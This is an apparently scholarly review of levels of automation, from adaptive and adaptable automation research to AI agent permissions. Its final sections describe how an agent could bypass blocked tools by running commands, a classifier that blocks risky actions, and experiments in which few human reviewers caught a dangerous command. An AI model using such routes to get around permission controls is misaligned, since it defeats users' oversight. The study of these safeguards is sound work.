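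Playbook takes its name from team sports, where a captain can start a complicated, rehearsed sequence by calling its name. An operator using Playbook similarly chooses a named plan and adds as much or as little detail as they want. For a play called "search an area", the operator might mark only the area and leave the software to choose the aircraft, plan their routes and check that the plan is feasible. With more time, or a reason for concern, the operator might also specify two aircraft, forbid flight over a village and set part of a route. The software would plan within these limits.

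The play therefore has no fixed level of automation. Each detail the operator sets lowers the level for one subtask without changing the others. This requires the shared model of subtasks, because software that treated the search as one indivisible job could not apply an instruction about a route.

Miller and Parasuraman describe a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. Leaving more to the software reduces the operator's work but makes it harder to predict exactly what the software will do. Delegation lets the operator choose a different balance for each task, but it doesn't remove the trade-off.

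Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple version in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision of multiple robots*. People directed a team of simulated robots in capture the flag. They did better when they could use both plays and manual control than when they had only one of these, though their workload rose slightly. In a further experiment, people did better with flexible interfaces than with restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight, which suggests that choice helps as long as the operator has time to use it.

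### Comparing system and operator control

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues (2006) compared the two arrangements in *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System for Invoking Automation*. Participants monitored gauges, managed resources and did a tracking task that could be manual or automatic. The system switched the tracking according to the participant's brain activity in one experiment, and participants switched it themselves in the other.

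People using the adaptive system had a lower workload and knew more about the gauge settings. Those who controlled the switching themselves did worse at managing resources. This supports the view that deciding when to use automation is itself a task that competes with the rest of the work.

However, the comparison is between two experiments, so differences between their participants could have contributed to the result. People who control the switching may also choose a different amount of automation. A yoked experiment would replay the adaptive group's switches to one new group of participants and the self-chosen switches to another, which would separate the effect of having to choose from the effect of how good the choices were.

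Sauer and colleagues reached less favourable conclusions about adaptive systems in experiments published in 2012 and 2013. In Johnson's account, they found no clear benefit of either adaptive or adaptable automation for performance on the main task when stress was low. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and were more self-confident. Adaptive automation that responded to poor performance sometimes led to more workload, fatigue and anxiety than adaptable automation or automation that responded to events.

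The type of trigger may explain much of the disagreement. In Bailey's experiment, the system responded to brain activity, which participants couldn't easily observe. When a system steps in after mistakes, people learn that they are failing, and Johnson suggests that they may worry about this while they work. An event trigger implies nothing about the operator. If this explanation is right, the result of comparing adaptive with adaptable automation depends heavily on which adaptive system the experimenters build.

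### Operators who don't ask for help

Vogl and colleagues object that adaptable automation gives an overtaxed pilot another task. Rouse argued similarly in 1988 that the aid will probably have to start the change, because the person who needs its help already has too much to do.

Operators may also misjudge their own condition. For this reason, Hinss, Brock and Roy (2022), in *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, prefer adaptive systems when the aim is to respond to an operator's mental state. They cite a study in which professional train drivers worked simulated eight-hour shifts. Moderately fatigued drivers did unnecessary things, such as braking too often, but extremely fatigued drivers mostly failed to act when they should have. A driver in that condition could easily also fail to ask for help.

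The case for system control is even stronger when the operator has too little to do. An overloaded controller has a motive to ask for relief, but people who have stopped monitoring a reliable system usually think everything is fine, and few would volunteer to do the job by hand for ten minutes. The system doesn't have to measure the operator's state, though, since a fixed schedule helped in the 1996 experiment.

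All of this shows only that operators can misjudge when they need help, and automatic detectors can misjudge it too. The workload detector, for example, triggers 140 times per 1,000 minutes and catches 45 of the 50 overloaded minutes. Suppose a needless takeover carries a penalty of 3 units and each offer or request for help carries a penalty of 0.5. Left alone, the controller asks for help in 20 of the 50 overloaded minutes. If the system offers help instead, the controller accepts 70% of the justified offers and 10% of the rest. All these penalties and rates are invented.

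| Who decides | Overloaded minutes with help | Needless takeovers | Offers or requests | Net gain if help is worth 10 units a minute | Net gain if it is worth 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System switches by itself | 45 | 95 | 0 | 165 | 1,065 |
| Controller asks | 20 | 0 | 20 | 190 | 590 |
| System offers, controller accepts | 31.5 | 9.5 | 140 | 216.5 | 846.5 |

When help is worth 10 units a minute, offers do best because the controller screens out most of the false triggers. At 30 units, automatic switching does best because losing a minute of help outweighs several needless takeovers. A more accurate detector also favors automatic switching. If false triggers fell from 95 to 9.5, automatic switching would gain about 422 units even at 10 units a minute, compared with about 285 for offers.

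The acceptance rates matter as much as the detector. If overloaded controllers ignored most offers, the middle arrangement would lose its advantage when help was most valuable.

### Surprises when the system switches

When a system changes its level of automation by itself, the operator may not notice, like the controller who waits for an instruction that the conflict tool no longer sends. Students in the radar experiment could make a similar mistake. When the action stage was automated, they could clear an aircraft with one click instead of two. A student who didn't notice that the automation had switched off could click once and move on, leaving the aircraft without a clearance. Clicking twice while it was on would only have wasted effort.

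Returning a task to the operator is generally riskier than taking it away, because nobody may end up doing it. Johnson notes that people may also fail to take over in an emergency because they expect the automation to adapt to it.

Operators can protect themselves by checking the mode often, but the extra work offsets some of the benefit of automation. Kaber and colleagues point out that automation that comes and goes without notice may look unreliable to its user. Johnson describes a study in which a system changed modes so often, or with so little explanation, that people wondered whether it was broken.

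Adaptable automation largely avoids these surprises because the operator makes the change. But people forget what they have switched on, and a play may set off actions that its caller did not foresee.

### Offers, vetoes and notice

In mixed arrangements, the operator and the computer share authority over changing the level of automation. Designers can rate this decision on the ten-level scale like any other. It is at level 5 if the computer offers to switch and at level 6 if the computer switches unless the operator vetoes it. In the radar experiment, the decision was at the far end of the scale, because the computer decided when to help the students and did not inform them.

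*The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* (Clamann, 2003) compared changes in automation that the computer suggested with changes it imposed. Forty people did an air traffic control task, with a gauge as the trigger for changes. They had adaptive help with one of the four stages or, in the control group, no automation. Each person did one trial with suggested changes and one with imposed changes. During automated periods, they performed significantly better on the main task when the computer had only suggested the change.

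Clamann expected suggestions to do harm when the help concerned analysis or decisions, because considering a suggestion adds mental work, but there was no sign of this. This may be because people accepted help when they were ready to use it. However, the result covers only the automated periods. If people refused help in minutes when they needed it, the harm would show up in the manual periods. The experiment also had no group that received the same amount of help at unrelated times.

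Offers work well when a short delay is harmless. A veto works better when doing nothing would be dangerous, because the help still arrives if the operator is too busy to reply. Veyrié and colleagues use both arrangements for minor tasks and require the controller to be able to interrupt or reverse the assistance. Their display shows who is responsible for each task, which makes it less likely that a task is left with nobody doing it. In workshops, expert controllers discussed when changes should happen, how far ahead the display should preview them and how much it should explain. Too much explanation would add to the workload the assistant is supposed to reduce.

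Vogl and colleagues recommend clear signals of when and why control is changing, and ample warning before the automation hands over a task. Laboratory research on task switching supports giving notice. Hinss and colleagues describe an experiment in which people responded faster after a switch if they had longer to prepare, although the total time, including preparation, increased. In another experiment, switching impaired performance more as people became tired, so an operator might need more warning near the end of a shift than at the start.

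There is much less evidence about overrides. Johnson recommends making them very quick, with a spoken phrase or a double tap, but gives no estimate of how much they improve results. An override can help only if the operator notices the change in level and can do the work. It can also defeat the purpose of a change. For example, an operator who has stopped monitoring properly might cancel a scheduled period of manual control because it seems unnecessary. A designer might therefore let operators postpone such a period for a few minutes but not skip it.

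## Whether several scales predict performance or only describe designs

An automation profile records how much of each stage a machine performs, but a designer also needs to know how well people will work with the machine. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that adding scales will help. They accept that researchers could set levels by stage, function or context instead of using a single scale, but they argue that the resulting theory could describe each division of work as a unique case and give designers no general predictions.

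The dilemma arises because predictions rely on grouping similar systems. Researchers can pool results from the many systems that fit the description "level 5", but those systems may have too little in common for the results to carry over. A profile with a level for every stage, function and context describes one system closely, but hardly any other system will share it.

### 625 profiles

If each of the four stages has five levels, there are 5⁴ = 625 possible profiles. Testing each profile with 12 people would take 7,500 participants and cover only one task. The 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis would have covered 72 profiles, or about 12%, if each had tested four that no other experiment tested.

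Setting levels by function and context as well makes the number of possible designs very large. Four systems on a flight deck, each with its own profile, have 625⁴, or about 153 billion, possible combinations. An adaptive tool that uses one profile in light traffic, another in normal traffic and a third in heavy traffic has 625³, or about 244 million, possible arrangements.

However, nobody needs to test every profile if the effects follow a simple pattern. If each stage affected performance separately, researchers would need 17 numbers: a baseline and four numbers per stage, one for each level above the lowest. If pairs of stages also interacted, each of the six pairs would add at most 16 more, for a total of up to 113. A well-funded programme could perhaps estimate that many for one task. Having 625 profiles therefore doesn't rule out prediction, but prediction requires some regularity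 across them. The main disagreement is about whether any such regularity holds outside the laboratory.

In 1985, Harold Price wrote that methods of function allocation presumed a large store of data on human performance that designers could adjust to the conditions of a new system. "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will," he concluded. Jamieson and Skraaning, who quote him more than 30 years later, agree, and they don't expect their field to find the resources to prove him wrong.

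They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, because their behaviour emerges from interactions that nobody can work out in advance. This claim must have limits, or their own simulator experiments wouldn't help designers either. They want researchers to build prototypes, test them in realistic conditions and extract design principles from the results. This approach also requires some regularity from one plant to the next, though of a more local kind than a universal theory of levels needs.

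### The drilling engineers

One of their examples comes from oil drilling. At a Society of Petroleum Engineers workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a chief software architect at the oilfield services company Schlumberger, reviewed Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and Endsley and Kaber's scheme. A technical group on drilling automation had discussed the idea of levels at five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone at the workshop found it useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the room, asked whether he had understood correctly, Chapman replied that the group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

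This is one expression of opinion in one industry, and people may stay silent for many reasons. Both schemes also give a whole system a single number, so the example is stronger evidence against single scales than against profiles, which rate a system on several scales.

Jamieson and Skraaning's own design work raises a problem for profiles too. While planning highly automated nuclear plants, they had to decide whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. Either decision could leave the level of automation at every stage unchanged, and they found no useful guidance on these questions in research on levels.

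### Finer models or a simpler one

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to an article by David Kaber that opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. Kaber had co-written the 1999 list of ten levels. As EE World Online reported, he acknowledged several criticisms of levels, including that they don't identify who is responsible for outcomes and may not address the right design question. He also accepted that a theoretical description of levels matters little for design unless researchers can connect it to how people perform.

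Kaber's (2019) remedy, described in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, is to add detail to the SAE driving levels. For each level, the framework would specify how the division of work affects the driver's performance, workload and situation awareness in both normal and abnormal conditions. An entry for level 3 might, for example, record how long drivers take to resume control when the car signals them to.

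Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason to expect more detail to produce better predictions. They cite Jordan's 1963 argument that when diligent research on function allocation reaches a dead end, the likely cause is faulty concepts rather than missing facts. More detail also requires more data, because going from five levels per stage to seven would raise the number of profiles from 625 to 2,401.

Kaber suggests feeding performance data from systems in service into the models for the next version, so his proposal works better for systems that have a predecessor. An air traffic authority replacing a conflict tool could have years of records on how controllers used the old one, but the designers of a completely new system would have nothing comparable. He also expects designers to combine levels with other methods. They would use an existing list of levels early on to identify feasible ways of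 dividing the work, and his more detailed version during the detailed design, but would rely on the other methods to test prototypes.

Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, replies that both simplifying and elaborating his trade-off model can address some of Kaber's concerns. The simplification is the degree of automation, which lets one rule, the routine-failure trade-off, cover many profiles. But the rule predicts only the direction of a change, and the nuclear experiment gave reason to doubt even that for plant faults. Kaber summarizes Wickens as saying that elaboration is needed because people's responses sometimes change abruptly from one level to the next.

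### Software that predicts performance

Wickens also helped build three NASA-funded software tools designed to predict more than the direction of an effect. All three include a model of how people notice unexpected changes on a display. People notice a change sooner if it stands out and is less unexpected, and later if they are busy or looking elsewhere.

The Automation Design Advisor Tool rates designs for the flight management computer. Five experts used it to rate three designs, and their ratings put the designs in the order its developers had expected. Three designs can be ordered in six ways, so a tool with no predictive value would produce that order by chance one time in six.

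MIDAS-FAST predicts how operators of a robotic arm will handle failures. Its predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of Li and colleagues' experiment across three degrees of automation. If this correlation was calculated from three averages, one per condition, unrelated numbers would produce one at least that high about 8% of the time.

The third tool, S-PRINT, has the best evidence. Participants in its test controlled the robotic arm while managing a simulated cabin-air system. A decision aid helped them with faults until the end of the experiment, when it unexpectedly gave no advice. Across four conditions, predicted and actual times correlated at 0.99 for detecting a fault and 0.88 for repairing it. If the predicted and actual averages were unrelated, four pairs would produce positive correlations at least that high about 0.5% and 6% of the time, respectively.

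Predicted times can correlate highly with actual times and still be inaccurate. If a tool predicts 10, 20 and 30 seconds and people take 30, 60 and 90, the correlation is perfect, but every prediction is only a third of the actual time. The tools' developers also admit that it is virtually impossible to validate every output of a model that predicts many aspects of performance.

Still, these tools offer a way around part of the dilemma. S-PRINT uses the degree of automation as one of four inputs. The other three, which an automation profile does not include, are the automation's reliability, how conspicuous the sign of a failure is, and whether a failed aid gives wrong advice or none. The model of noticing carries over from one system to another, but each tool also needed a detailed model of its own task. A designer can therefore get predictions that go beyond a general tendency, but they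 require a good deal of work on the particular system and more information than the level of automation.

### Function allocation as an art

Sheridan was less hopeful than Kaber or Wickens. He argued in the special issue that a science of function allocation may be unachievable, and that designing large systems will remain mostly a matter of "experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Sheridan had long been interested in this question. *Can The Allocation of Function Between Humans and Machines Ever be Done...* (Sheridan, Hancock and colleagues, 1998) summarises a debate that he organised the year before and chaired with Price, who commented at the end. Harold Van Cott and Richard Pew argued that nobody could ever allocate functions rationally, while David Woods and Peter Hancock argued that people could.

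In 2018, Sheridan largely conceded that levels don't yield predictions, but that doesn't mean they have failed. According to his book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the ten levels in the original paper were never intended as guidance for design. Levels can help people compare designs without predicting how well those designs will perform. But this defence doesn't work for anyone who claims, as *Designing automation for human use* does, that the stage model provides an objective basis for choosing levels.

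### The substitution argument

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, reject the assumption of substitution, that a machine can take over a piece of work while the rest of the job stays the same. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for lists like Fitts's.) Methods that allocate functions rely on this assumption however many scales they use. Dekker and Woods argue that automation instead transforms how people work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A quantitative account of who does what misses these effects, so they think designers should ask how to make people and automation "get along together".

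With the conflict tool at level 6, for example, the controller has to watch the countdown, judge whether the tool's choice makes sense and remember which aircraft the tool is handling. This work didn't exist before the tool, so dividing up a list of the controller's original tasks leaves it out.

Parasuraman and colleagues don't make this mistake in its simplest form, since their design procedure starts from the effects on the operator. But the profile has no entry for supervising the tool, so a designer has to work out the new tasks separately. Two designers who agree on the profile may list different tasks.

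Changing the levels during operation doesn't remove this problem. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, note that adaptive allocation arose from the hope that shifting responsibilities between people and machines would better suit changing situations. But people and machines share many functions in complex systems, and automating one subtask makes them depend on each other in new ways. Moving the subtask back and forth adds more dependencies, such as the need to know who has it now.

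In driving, a person and a machine can share the steering without dividing it. In haptic shared control, a motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel while the driver also steers, and the two forces together determine where the car goes. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that a driver might share the steering in this way while adaptive cruise control handles the speed alone. Someone could give the shared steering a middle level of automation, but the same level might describe a system that steers by itself half the time. With shared steering the driver can feel what the system is doing throughout, while a driver using the other system has to notice when it hands the steering back.

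De Winter and colleagues agree that sharing control works better in moderately complex surroundings and trading control works better in simple ones. They based this view more on debate than on experiments, because few studies have compared the two directly.

### One task described both ways

Matthew Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues begin design with how people and machines depend on each other. Their approach, coactive design, uses interdependence analysis. For each step of a task, a designer asks what the person and the machine must be able to observe about each other and predict, and how one can direct the other.

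Suppose the conflict tool detects two converging aircraft and recommends that the northbound one descend. The controller has just agreed over the radio to keep that aircraft at its altitude because its pilot reported turbulence below. The tool has no record of the agreement.

The tool's profile might be (8, 8, 4, 1). The tool processes most of the radar data, predicts the conflict and suggests one solution, which the controller then gives to the pilot by voice. The profile is accurate, and a manager could use it to compare the tool with a rival product, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the agreement about turbulence matters.

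An interdependence analysis of the same task might look like this.

| Step | What the controller needs from the tool | What the tool needs from the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find the conflict | How certain the prediction is | Any instructions given by radio but not yet entered |
| Choose a solution | A way to rule out an option and get another | The agreement about turbulence |
| Give the instruction | A warning if the prediction changes before the controller speaks | The instruction that the controller actually gave |
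| Check that the pilot complies | Whether the tool will raise an alert if the aircraft doesn't turn or descend | Whether the controller is already dealing with a late response |

The row on choosing a solution suggests an improvement: the controller could mark the northbound aircraft as unable to descend, and the tool would recalculate and recommend something else. Without this feature, the controller has to reject the advice and solve the conflict alone, so the tool stops helping just when the decision is difficult. The profile is (8, 8, 4, 1) with or without the feature, so two tools can have the same level at every stage and still differ in a way that probably affects performance.

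Interdependence analysis still faces Jamieson and Skraaning's dilemma. It identifies a feature worth building but doesn't predict how many errors the feature would prevent or how much time it would save. It is even more specific to each case than a profile is, and it only works if someone thinks of the turbulence. Kaber notes that it also requires data on what people and machines can do and on how the work will proceed, which is one reason he would use it after the early concept phase. Jamieson and Skraaning, who sympathise with the idea of teamwork, warn against treating any single concept, such as teamwork or trust, as the whole theory.

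### Human control as a separate dimension

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so that more of one need not mean less of the other, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. A phone camera, for example, adjusts focus and exposure automatically, but the user previews the picture, chooses when to take it and can tap the screen to change the focus. He recommends high automation alone for some tasks, such as inflating an airbag, which can't wait for a person, and high human control alone for others, such as playing the piano, which people usually want to do themselves.

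His most detailed example is a device that gives hospital patients pain relief.

| Design | Automation | Human control | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple drip | Low | Low | It delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. |
| Sensor-driven device | High | Low | It chooses the dose from the time of day, activity and body signals, none of which measures how much pain the patient feels. |
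| Patient's trigger | Low | High | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. The device blocks further doses for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over a few hours. |
| Combined device | High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the device chooses a safe dose from sensor data and information about the patient. |

Shneiderman's description of the combined device improves on a single scale, which would have to put the device somewhere between the trigger and the sensor-driven device. But separate levels for each function describe it at least as well. The patient decides when relief is needed, and the machine decides how much to give. By this description, the patient has less control over the dose than someone using the simple trigger, although Shneiderman puts both designs at the high end of human control.

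His automation dimension is also still a single scale, so it may give the same position to a device that senses a great deal but decides little and to one that does the reverse. He misreads the four-stage model when he criticises it for implying that full automation is the goal. Parasuraman and colleagues recommend that a computer do no more than suggest an option when a decision is risky.

The scheme does account for human control, which a profile can easily miss because control isn't the same as a share of the work. Someone who sets a thermostat does almost none of the work of heating the house but still determines the temperature. A list of functions can include "choose the temperature", but designers often list only what the machine has to do. Shneiderman also wants people to see what the machine is doing, get feedback on their actions and be able to reverse them. These aims have much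 in common with interdependence analysis, although he firmly rejects Johnson and colleagues' view that a computer can be a teammate.

The two-dimensional scheme differs from a profile partly in substance, but it predicts performance no better. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Until researchers develop them, two people could place the same device at different points.

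### Objections to one scale and to several

In 2012 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, recommended that the department stop debating definitions of levels of autonomy. Its reasoning, quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, was that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at once, and that each can have its own division of work between people and computers at any given time. This is a strong objection to rating a vehicle with a single number, but also a fairly good case for setting levels by function and context.

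Bradshaw and colleagues also raise seven objections of their own to levels of automation in general, but some are much weaker when a system has several scales.

| Objection to levels | Does it also apply to several scales? |
| --- | --- |
| They treat different kinds of work as equivalent. | Partly. Stages separate analysis, decisions and actions, but not teamwork. |
| It isn't always clear which of two levels is higher. | Partly. Profiles can leave systems unranked, but raters can still disagree within a stage. |
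| They ignore the context of the activity. | Less so if the levels change with context. |
| They make simultaneous activities look sequential. | Yes, and a list of stages may make it worse. |
| They cover the division of work but not teamwork. | Yes. |
| They don't require a system to be usable or understandable. | Yes. |
| They give designers too little guidance. | Yes, though somewhat less. |

The last objection is weaker against stages, because separating them allows at least one useful piece of advice, which is to be more careful about automating decisions than information. Experiments moderately support this advice, and a single scale for the whole system could not express it. The shortage of data, however, is a bigger problem for several scales than for one, because each additional scale multiplies the number of cases to test.

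Jamieson and Skraaning's dilemma is therefore a good reason not to expect a profile to predict performance by itself, but a much weaker reason to prefer a single scale. Moving to several scales would mean losing general predictions only if the single scale had provided reliable ones, and Jamieson and Skraaning argue that it never did for complex work.

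## Levels by stage, function and context in AI assistants and agents

Many AI tools for analysing data do the whole analysis and leave the user to accept or reject a single recommendation. This is about level 4 or 5 on the ten-level scale. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, repeat the older advice to first work out which steps need automating and how far. A tool might carry out the user's chosen action entirely by itself (level 10) but only suggest what the result means (level 4). They found that the studies of fully automatic analysis had not asked users what kind of help they wanted.

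The level also said little about how people would behave. Even at level 4, some studies found that experts accepted the AI's recommendations over their own judgment, while others didn't. Ziadeh and Knoche therefore sort studies by who is analysing the data, why, and what kind of data it is. Most of the studies that found over-reliance used crowd workers or tasks the participants had no stake in. All four that found none used experts on tasks like their real work. (The comparison is a bit loose, since the survey counts nine studies with over-reliance but cites one of them twice.)

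Order matters too, because people relied on the AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own hypothesis. A tool that shows its recommendation first can have the same profile as one that waits until the user has formed a hypothesis.

Monadjemi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of Mixed Initiative Visual Analytics in the Automation Renaissance*, rated 36 systems in which a person and a program analyse data together through charts and other displays. They found only five of the ten levels, which from their descriptions seem to be levels 2 to 5 and level 7. About half of the systems offered the user a few options, as at level 3. (The review gives both 18 and 20 as the number.)

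Part of the gap comes from the review's scope, which includes only systems whose developers called them "mixed-initiative", meaning that person and program both contribute. That definition nearly rules out levels 1 and 10. It doesn't explain the absence of level 6, where the user has a veto, or levels 8 and 9, where the program doesn't always report what it did. Monadjemi and colleagues also used one overall scale instead of one per stage, so their results can't show whether these systems automate analysis more than decisions.

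Newer systems don't always have higher levels. Voyager, one of the 36, designed the whole chart and showed it to the user, while its successor left part of the design to the user. Only eight of the 36 papers compared a person and program working together with a person or program working alone, so the popularity of level 3 is not evidence that it works best.

### A coaching aid rated 10, 10, 1 and 1

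Arakawa and Yakura (2022), in *Human-AI communication for human-human communication*, assign a level of automation to each stage of their tool REsCUE. It helps executive coaches, who have to read a client's posture and gestures while running a conversation. The developers first tried existing programs that label emotions, but coaches began to ignore the labels once these contradicted their own impressions.

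REsCUE builds a statistical model of the client's behaviour, finds the moments that are least likely under that model, and shows them next to typical moments for comparison. It doesn't label any behaviour and leaves the coach to decide what a change means, if anything, and what to ask next.

The developers rate this as (10, 10, 1, 1). Their reasoning follows the design procedure of Parasuraman and colleagues. Coaches miss cues because the session takes so much of their attention, the program detects changes reliably, and a coach can ignore a useless cue with little harm. Coaches are good at interpretation, however, while programs are bad at it, and a wrong reading can misdirect the session.

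Both ratings of 10 are debatable. The coach can still see the client and notice what REsCUE has missed, so the tool is closer to highlighting information than to filtering it. If analysis means interpreting information, the coach does the more important part of it. Another rater might give something like (8, 5, 1, 1). The two ratings of 1 seem much harder to dispute, and they distinguish REsCUE from a tool that tells the coach what to say.

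### Permissions for each tool

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Users can set a separate permission for each tool, which in effect sets a level of automation for each function.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) prints one such settings file. The file lets Claude Code read and edit files and run commands without asking. It blocks web searches and common download commands, presumably to stop the agent from looking up the published results. It also blocks access to files that typically hold passwords and access keys.

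The table rates these permissions on the ten-level scale, alongside those of an invented agent that looks after a shop's website. Acting without asking, but where the user can see it, counts as level 7. Asking first is level 5, and anything the agent can't do is level 1.

| Function | Replication agent | Website agent (invented) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read project files | 7 | 7 |
| Read passwords and keys | 1 | 1 |
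| Edit project files | 7 | 7 |
| Run commands | 7 | 5 |
| Use the web | 1 | 7 |
| Spend money | 1 | 5 |

The settings file has no rule about spending, but an agent without web access has little chance to buy anything. Neither agent ranks above the other, because the first can run commands more freely and the second has more freedom to use the web and spend money.

Running commands is hard to restrict separately because a command can do most of the other things in the table. Blocking the web search tool doesn't by itself stop the agent from writing a short program that opens a web page. The settings file also turns on a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what commands can reach. The sandbox prevents such workarounds only if it blocks the same files and connections that the tool settings block.

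*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. It says 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same thing. Even if such a user had strict rules for every other tool, the agent could get around most of them by running commands.

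### Approval that depends on risk, uncertainty or the user's record

Claude Code used to ask before each action by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, Claude Code looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to manual approval.

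The trigger here is the risk of the action, whereas much of the research on adaptive automation tried to measure the operator's workload. The same action can also be treated differently depending on the circumstances. For instance, before the agent uploads code, the classifier checks whether the destination is public or private. A fixed permission for uploading would be too loose for public destinations and too strict for private ones.

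Agents can also stop when they are unsure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

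*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that uses the user's past approvals to decide whether to check before starting a plan. If the user has approved nearly everything so far, the agent skips the check for low-risk plans. Signs of high risk, such as a change to security-sensitive files, still trigger it. The evaluation used personas with set habits, one of which approved 95% of requests, so it shows that the agent responds to past approvals but does not show that real users are better off.

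An approval record is also hard to interpret. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous. A careful user who rejects every dangerous request and 2% of the safe ones approves about 97% of all requests. A careless user who rejects 3% at random also approves 97%. Dropping the checks would remove a real safeguard for the careful user but almost none for the careless one, who needs some other kind of protection. Hedwig's exception for high-risk changes limits this problem if Hedwig detects those changes.

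### How much freedom users grant

Experienced users of Claude Code give it more freedom. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, that share had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The interruption rate nearly doubled, but about 91% of turns still ran without an interruption.

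It is also unclear how much of this is supervision that matters for safety. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, but another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who disliked the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so part of the trend could reflect who stayed. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting to change it.

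In agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. The drop is less worrying because complex tasks are not always risky, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of all actions were irreversible. These estimates were made by Anthropic's own model, which tended to report human involvement where there was none.

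### Whether people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic also tested human review. It paid 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Research on complacency would predict this decline, since nearly all the earlier requests had been harmless.

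Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If users behaved like these testers, adding their approval to auto mode would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, but they would have to be asked before every action.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, as it was about to change the default. More importantly, the comparison covers only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so a designer also needs to know how often auto mode blocks safe ones, which the experiment doesn't measure.

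Anthropic's second comparison is weaker. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and they might have kept manual approval for their most delicate work.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval but only 3% of its requests to carry out single actions. They may review plans more carefully, or they may just have more preferences about plans than about commands. If they do review plans more carefully, one approval at the decision stage could be more useful than dozens at the action stage.

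The experiment supports applying the findings on complacency to agents. It doesn't test the routine-failure trade-off, because nobody had to take over the work after the agent failed. It also doesn't compare wrong information with wrong advice, as the experiment on aircraft icing did. Designers who apply findings on either point to agents are relying on evidence from cockpits, control rooms and simulators. The same is true of the benefits of well-timed changes in level, because Hedwig's personas have no workload to reduce, and of skill loss, because a single session is too short to reveal it.

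### Five roles for the user

Researchers still propose single scales. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's autonomy as how far its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They name each of their five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request. |
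| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, asking the user for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for something risky. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions, and the user can only monitor it. |

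Feng and colleagues illustrate the lower levels with a request to research the economic impact of generative AI. At level 1, the user decides what to read and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a plan and collects the findings. The user can pause the agent or comment on its work but can't edit the work directly. The model and tools are the same at both levels, which supports their main argument that developers choose how much autonomy an agent has, rather than autonomy being a by-product of capability.

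They distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on an agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. So even this scale needs a second dimension to describe what an agent might do.

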